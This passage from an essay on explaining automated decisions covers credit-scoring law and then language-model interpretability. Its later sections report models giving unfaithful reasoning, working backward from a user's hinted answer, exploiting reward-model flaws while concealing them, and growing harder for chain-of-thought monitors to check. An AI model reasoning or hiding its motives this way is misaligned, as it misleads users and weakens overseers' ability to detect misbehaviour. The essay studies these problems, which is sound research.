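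These objections mostly concern advice about the future. They matter less when someone is contesting a decision already made, which was the purpose the Court emphasized. A customer whose record shows a late payment that never happened has good grounds for complaint, whether or not they could have done anything about it.

More seriously, a counterfactual explanation does not show that the rule is fair. "With five years at your address you would have received the contract" is true of the phone company's score, but it gives no reason to treat people who moved recently as bad customers. Many of them may be students, refugees or people who moved for work. The customer can dispute the number of years on her record, but to dispute the 15 points she would need to know how well time at an address predicts unpaid bills. Neither the steps nor a changed input can provide that justification.

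However, a counterfactual explanation can sometimes provide evidence of unfairness. Sex was among the data the Vienna expert mentioned. If changing only the entry for sex would have reversed a refusal, the applicant would have a strong basis for alleging discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make the same point about race, but warn that an explanation that changes some other feature and leaves race alone does not prove that race was irrelevant. And a company that can choose which explanation to give is unlikely to choose the most damaging one.

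### What people wanted to know about a decision tree

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested alternatives to the path, which should have satisfied people if white-box models needed no explanation. They wrote programs that explained decision trees' predictions in English, then asked people to judge the explanations in two user studies.

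The first study compared an explanation that followed the tree's path with one that also addressed a likely surprise. One tree decided whether a childcare center should accept a child, and it gave priority to a child whose current childcare was good. This seems odd, because in the data 54 percent of children with good childcare went on the waiting list and only 11 percent got priority. The longer explanation began with these figures, then added that among children in average health whose parents had challenging jobs, those with good childcare were almost certain to get priority. A second tree predicted which customers would leave a telephone company.

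Participants rated the explanations on completeness, unnecessary material, how well they helped people understand the prediction, and how much they encouraged people to act on it. Explanations that addressed a surprise generally did at least as well as the bare path on completeness, understanding and willingness to act. Participants valued these explanations most when they had expected a different outcome than the tree predicted. The programs used the data to work out what someone might expect, so Maruf and colleagues do not claim that the explanations addressed what participants believed.

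In their second study, Maruf and colleagues used a decision tree that classified people as having a high or low risk of coronary heart disease. Each participant received a basic explanation and the goal of understanding the prediction, changing it or keeping it the same. They could then choose among six follow-up questions and rate the answers. Whatever the goal, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a specific different prediction. Participants rated the answer highly for changing the prediction, but also found it useful for the other two goals. The popularity of the other questions varied with the goal, so the researchers recommended tailoring explanations to what people are trying to do.

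These results support the Court's suggestion, but they measure only what people thought of the explanations. People who like an answer may still misunderstand the model, and the participants were not contesting real decisions. One answer in the second study also shows how a correct explanation could mislead. The answer, for a 45-year-old non-smoker, was that the low-risk prediction would stay the same if any one of several factors changed, including blood pressure and diabetes. This was true of the tree, provided nothing else changed, but a reader could easily take it as medical advice that diabetes does not matter for the heart.

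### How courts have applied the judgment

Two weeks after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body to draw its members' attention to the right. Later that year noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organization, published a decision against a company that had failed to answer a man's request properly. The company had not told him whether an automated decision existed or given him meaningful information about the logic involved.

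Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the judgment to SCHUFA in four rulings on October 21, 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant, who had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies about him. The table rated each type of data, such as his past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs. For requests from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and nothing in the letter explained the difference.

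The judges considered this letter inadequate if the scores had decided whether companies would deal with him. In that case, SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at each rating, how it weighed the types of data against one another, and obvious puzzles such as why the scores varied so widely. Like the EU Court, the judges did not require a complex formula or every step of the calculation. They rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would expose a trade secret. But as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, SCHUFA won all four appeals, because a lower court in Dresden had not established whether the scores had affected the claimants. That court must now rehear the cases.

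The judges also set a limit that matters more for justification. According to Pfitzer, they held that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of how informative a score is, because the scientific soundness of a scoring model lies outside the right of access. A person can therefore find out that a short credit history counted heavily against him, but cannot use this right to learn whether a short history predicts unpaid debts.

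The right also depends on harm. In Germany, the claimant has to show that another company relied heavily on the score in a decision about him. The judges made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company made an unfavorable decision at around the same time, a court will presume that the score led to the decision unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), nevertheless calls the rulings a dangerous course for the future.

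Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has likewise held that an only possible effect on a person does not trigger the right. On June 11, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, it also decided that the general economic statistics a credit agency uses in a score are not by themselves personal data. It overturned a finding that an agency had violated a man's right of access by withholding them. Those statistics may partly explain why the agency scores people as it does, so this ruling, too, makes the grounds for the rule harder to learn.

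### The reasons an American lender has to give

American law has required reasons for much longer. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to name the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

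These notices contain less than a counterfactual explanation. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short, or how much longer it would have to be. The notice must give the lender's actual reasons, but it does not have to justify them. For example, if a scoring system uses the age of an applicant's car and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

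Regulation B also leaves lenders some choice in how they pick the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each feature with the average among people who barely passed. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. Suppose the phone customer above were applying for a loan under the same scoring rule:

| Feature | Her points | Average, people who barely passed | Average, all applicants |
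|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Years since first account | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Late payments | −60 | −30 | −20 |
| Recent applications | −20 | −10 | −10 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 30 points behind on late payments and 15 on her address. Compared with all applicants, she is 40 points behind on late payments and 60 on her address, so her address is now the larger gap. If the lender gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which comparison it used. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan treat American notices and counterfactual explanations as closely related because both pick out a few features and let the company choose which ones.

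Still, the American rule has practical advantages over the European one. A refused applicant does not have to prove that the decision was fully automated or that a score from another company was decisive. The lender must also give its reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them, within 30 days of receiving a completed application. CK was still trying to get an explanation more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favor.

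### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that a company or public body makes based on certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those meant to detect financial fraud.

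The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose loan application a bank employee rejected after looking at a score. The duty falls on whoever used the system to decide, which in CK's case would have been the phone operator and not the scoring company. An operator that buys scores could describe how much weight it gave a score, but it may know little about how the seller calculated it and would need the seller's help to explain it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so in a case like CK's the GDPR would still come first.

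In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments that changed the timetable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the package as mostly cosmetic and a way of buying time. The resulting regulation gives Annex III systems another 16 months, until December 2, 2027, to comply with the main requirements (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Parliament expects the law to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

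The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it applies from the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so a company that received a request before December 2027 could argue that the duty had not yet begun. A borrower refused credit in late 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

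## Language models: written reasoning and computed steps

Someone at the company has to write the reasons for a credit score, but a language model can explain its own answers when asked. The EU Court wanted explanations that a layperson can follow and that describe the procedure actually applied. A language model's explanation is nearly always easy to follow, but it may describe a procedure that the model did not use. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model how it had added two numbers, it described the method that children learn at school, although it had used a different one.

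### Two records of one answer

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It adds each new token to the text, then runs again to produce the next one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position.

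An answer therefore leaves two records, the first of which is the arithmetic. Anyone with the weights and the text can repeat every multiplication and get the same numbers, so this record is complete and faithful. But it is unreadable, and Davis's remark that replaying a program's calculations explains little applies much more strongly to it than to the electrical network he had in mind.

The other record is the text that the model wrote before its answer. In many current models, this text includes long reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. It can affect the answer because every token in it becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. But it may leave out some of what influenced the answer, and it may describe steps that never took place.

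In a decision tree, the written reasoning and the computed steps are the same. A path such as "No stable job, savings below 5,000 dollars, refuse" is readable and lists only tests that the program ran, though some of those tests may have made no difference to the decision.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the computation behind the answer and found two calculations running in parallel.

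| | The model's written account | The traced computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5 | A memorized fact: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5 |
| Size of the sum | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A rough estimate: something near 36 plus something near 60 is near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

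Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through the gradual adjustment of its weights, and training does not force the explanation to match the method.

The written account is false as a trace explanation but excellent as a justification, since anyone who follows it can confirm that 95 is the right answer. MYCIN had the opposite problem with its tetracycline rule, which it could report faithfully but not justify.

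The need for a memorized table of last digits follows from the way a neuron adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose a single neuron were to recognize pairs of numbers that add up to 5, and write g(x, y) for its total when the numbers are x and y. Because x and y make separate contributions to the total,

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4).

If the neuron responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the neuron wrongly responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no neuron can recognize a sum directly from the two numbers. The network needs an intermediate step, which the table provides.

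The model also used the same table in text that has little to do with sums, such as a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. To predict the year of publication, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Building an attribution graph

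*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these findings. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate results that led to one token of the model's output on one text.

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues considered neurons a poor choice for the parts of such a diagram, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They found neurons easier to interpret when strongly active, and thought the rest of the method could still give useful results with them. But they preferred to train a second network to stand in for the layers of neurons. They call its parts "features", but "units" is clearer here because "feature" can also mean an input such as age or income.

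Training makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × S

Here y is the output of one layer of neurons in the original model, and ŷ is the second network's reconstruction of it. The sum runs over all the layers. S grows with the number of active units and the strength of their effects. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few units at a time. The largest version of the second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units. In these networks, only about a hundred units are typically active at each token. Researchers label a unit by reading passages of text that activate it.

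To explain one answer, they then proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model on the text, record where the attention layers moved information, and hold those movements fixed.
2. They replace the neurons with the units. Wherever the result differs from the original, they add a correction, called an error node. With the corrections, the substitute gives exactly the original model's output for this text.
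3. They calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. A unit with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions that reach a unit add up to its total input.
4. They delete the parts that have little influence on the final token. This usually removes nine out of ten units and loses about 20 percent of what the graph explained.

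What remains can still contain hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related units by hand and draw a simpler diagram. The two calculations in the table above come from a diagram of this kind.

### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes an imitation of an opaque model, which is the kind of explanation Rudin distrusts. Ameisen and colleagues give some grounds for that distrust. In their tests on a smaller language model, the best imitation without corrections chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test passages. The corrections make the outputs match, but the researchers acknowledge that two networks can produce the same output in different ways.

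Researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They suppress a group of units, let the model continue, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Zeller tested causes in the GCC compiler in much the same way.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for "ends in 6", the model confidently gave 98 as the sum of 36 and 59. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model gave 91. They warn against reading much into the exact digits. The stronger evidence is that suppressing the last-digit calculation left the rough estimate of 92 mostly intact. A model that carried the 1 would have needed the result from the ones to work out the tens.

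Even a graph that passes such tests leaves out a lot. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. The graph is much easier to read than the arithmetic, but unlike the arithmetic, it is not guaranteed to be complete and faithful.

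Sometimes the graph and the written account agree. Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Although the question didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", the graph contained units for it, and the strongest inputs to those units came from the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these units, the model suggested asking about appetite instead. Loss of appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, and units for those disorders had also been active.

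In this case, the model's written reason described a step it had actually taken. For another patient, a man with shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and listed reasons. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared diagnoses at all. Both replies would look equally well reasoned to a doctor.

### When the answer comes from a hint

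A wrong explanation of how a language model calculated a sum does little harm if the sum is right. A wrong explanation matters more when the reader would object to the real cause of the answer.

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. They added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) According to the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. The model had worked backward from the suggested answer, then presented the result as a step toward it.

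The researchers checked this by suppressing the units for 4, for 5 or for the division, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the answer that the user suggested, and the written solution consistently ended at the new one. For comparison, they used a similar problem with the square root of 64, which the model could work out. It always found 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever the user had suggested, though it sometimes wavered on the way.

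Researchers can use hints to test written reasoning on a large scale because changing the suggested answer requires no access to the inside of the model. They ask a question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, that is evidence that the hint caused the change, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models, partly by using such hints on GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions. A second program, called a monitor, reads the reasoning but not the final answer and tries to identify the outside influence. In related tests, the influence is a stored fact about the user or a suggestion that encourages a wrong moral judgment.

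These tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers report that reading models' reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehavior, but warn that this may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three things a monitor might look for, including influence (why the model gave an answer) and process (which steps it took, such as which theorem it applied). Written reasoning can reveal one without revealing the other. For example, a solution to the cosine problem could list every multiplication without mentioning that the user's guess had determined the result.

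Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, summarizes recent evidence that reasoning models often do not mention all the factors they use. Some may settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning that supposedly leads to it.

Training can also influence an answer when nothing in the question hints at it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training also penalized any mention of these flaws. When a user asked for top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from that point. In 42 percent, the model urged the reader to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56 percent it urged the reader to vote. Reward models with the supposed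 flaws would favor both habits. When the researchers suppressed the units for reward-model flaws, the figures fell to 6 percent and zero.

The same model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from units for recipes in general, and the units for reward-model flaws added only a little. Yet suppressing those few reward-model units changed the answer to "vegetables". A true explanation of the answer could therefore cite the recipe units, which contributed most to it, or the reward-model units, whose suppression changed it. The phone customer's refusal also had several true explanations.

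### Models that need to write less

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it, since the important steps then have to appear in the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how this depends on the way developers build a model. It measures how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when instructed to. Both abilities should make written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

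Language models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in the first and longest stage of training, because lower perplexity means better predictions. Some changes to the network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. Other training methods can increase a model's control over the content of its written reasoning: reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for successful answers, and training on text that other models produced.

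OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* supports that caution about control, finding across 12 models that the relation between control and what a monitor could detect depended on the kind of control and on the test. The evidence on perplexity looks firmer. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further results in which lower perplexity consistently goes with more ability to work without written reasoning, and calls on all the leading developers to publish their figures.

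The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

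The addition example also matters for harder problems. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's written account with its hidden computation for a sum that most adults can do in their heads. The hidden computation for a 40-minute problem is far longer, and a model asked for its method afterward can again give a textbook solution.

### Do the reasons have to match the steps?

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can often judge whether a decision is justified without a complete or even realistic account of the computation. An explanation is usually enough if it is brief and tracks the system's behavior well enough for people to predict what the system will do with other inputs. Such an explanation typically gives the beliefs and goals that would lead a person to the same decision.

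Zerilli's main argument is that a machine that takes over an official's job should normally face the same standard of explanation as the official, since human brains are at least as opaque as neural networks. When a town council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to preserve the area's parks and believes the ban is necessary to protect them. Residents can argue about those reasons, and nobody asks for scans of the members' brains. Prediction helps check whether the stated reasons are honest, because reasons that really led to the decision should predict the same result when the same situation comes up again.

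Zerilli argues that a reason of this kind gives someone who knows the subject what they need to judge a decision, not that it makes the decision right. One example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. The short statement "There is snow, so it is a wolf" predicts what the network will do and is enough to show that its reason is a bad one, without anyone examining the weights. Zerilli accepts that people need to look deeper when a system malfunctions, when a short explanation doesn't predict well, or when a correlation is baffling, as the asthma pattern was.

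By this standard, the model's account of carrying the 1 is acceptable. A reader can use it to predict the model's answers to ordinary sums, as long as the model adds correctly, and to check them. The solution to the cosine problem fails because the answer changed every time the user's suggestion did, which would not have happened if the model had calculated the cosine. So Zerilli's test distinguishes the harmless mismatch from the harmful one without an attribution graph.

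But Zerilli was writing about classifiers, such as programs that sort prisoners into risk groups, and assumed that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. By contrast, a dishonest parole officer's stated beliefs about a prisoner are a poor guide to his decisions if he secretly stands to gain from the prisoner's release. The model with the habit of recommending 911 was more like that officer than like a risk-scoring program, since its training had penalized it for revealing why it gave its answers.

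Wang sets a higher standard for explanation in discussing the use of language models to explain human decisions, such as why people accept one gamble and refuse another. A model may predict the choices accurately and give a plausible reason for each, for instance that people dislike losses more than they like gains. Wang accepts both as real achievements but argues that together they are not enough for an explanation, because one program could predict the choice and another, knowing only the prediction, could write a convincing story about it.

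An account deserves the stronger title only if the evidence favors it over rivals like that storyteller. Wang asks researchers to state exactly what the account is supposed to explain, name the weaker rivals that could produce the same evidence, find a test that would give different results for the account and its rivals, and limit the conclusion to what they tested. If the claim is that people dislike losses, they could present the same gamble once as a gain and once as a loss, and see whether the choices shift as the claim predicts. Better-written reasons would not distinguish the account from its rivals, because the storyteller can supply those too.

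In one well-known experiment, researchers secretly switched the results of people's choices, and the people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang also argues that the unreliability of human accounts is a reason to test what people say about themselves, as psychologists do, and does not justify accepting unreliable accounts from machines.

Wang warns that an account faithful to a model's computation may still be wrong about a person, so the paper does not directly settle how to treat a model's account of itself. But the demand to compare an explanation with its rivals is easy to apply here too. For the sum, an obvious rival is a program that sees the answer and then looks up the school method in a textbook. That program would have written exactly what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, so the written account is not evidence that the model carried a digit. The experiments on the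 original model do provide evidence about whether it did, because the two possibilities predict different results in those experiments.

Zerilli and Wang are partly answering different questions. Someone who only wants to know whether 95 is correct can check it with the school method, but an engineer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong needs to know how the model computes them. Zerilli and Wang also disagree less once someone has to show that an explanation matches a model's behavior. Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's savings are too low. The bank could raise the savings figure and see whether the recommendation changes, but it would also have to change things that the stated reason leaves out, such as the applicant's name or a note in which an employee calls the applicant unreliable. If deleting the note reverses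 the recommendation while the savings stay the same, the written reason was incomplete at best.

Such tests cover only the changes somebody thinks to try. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma pattern because they could read it in a rule, which is a large part of why Rudin prefers white-box models. In a language model, a similar influence may appear in neither the question nor the reasoning, and a bank that doesn't suspect the employee's note has no reason to try deleting it.
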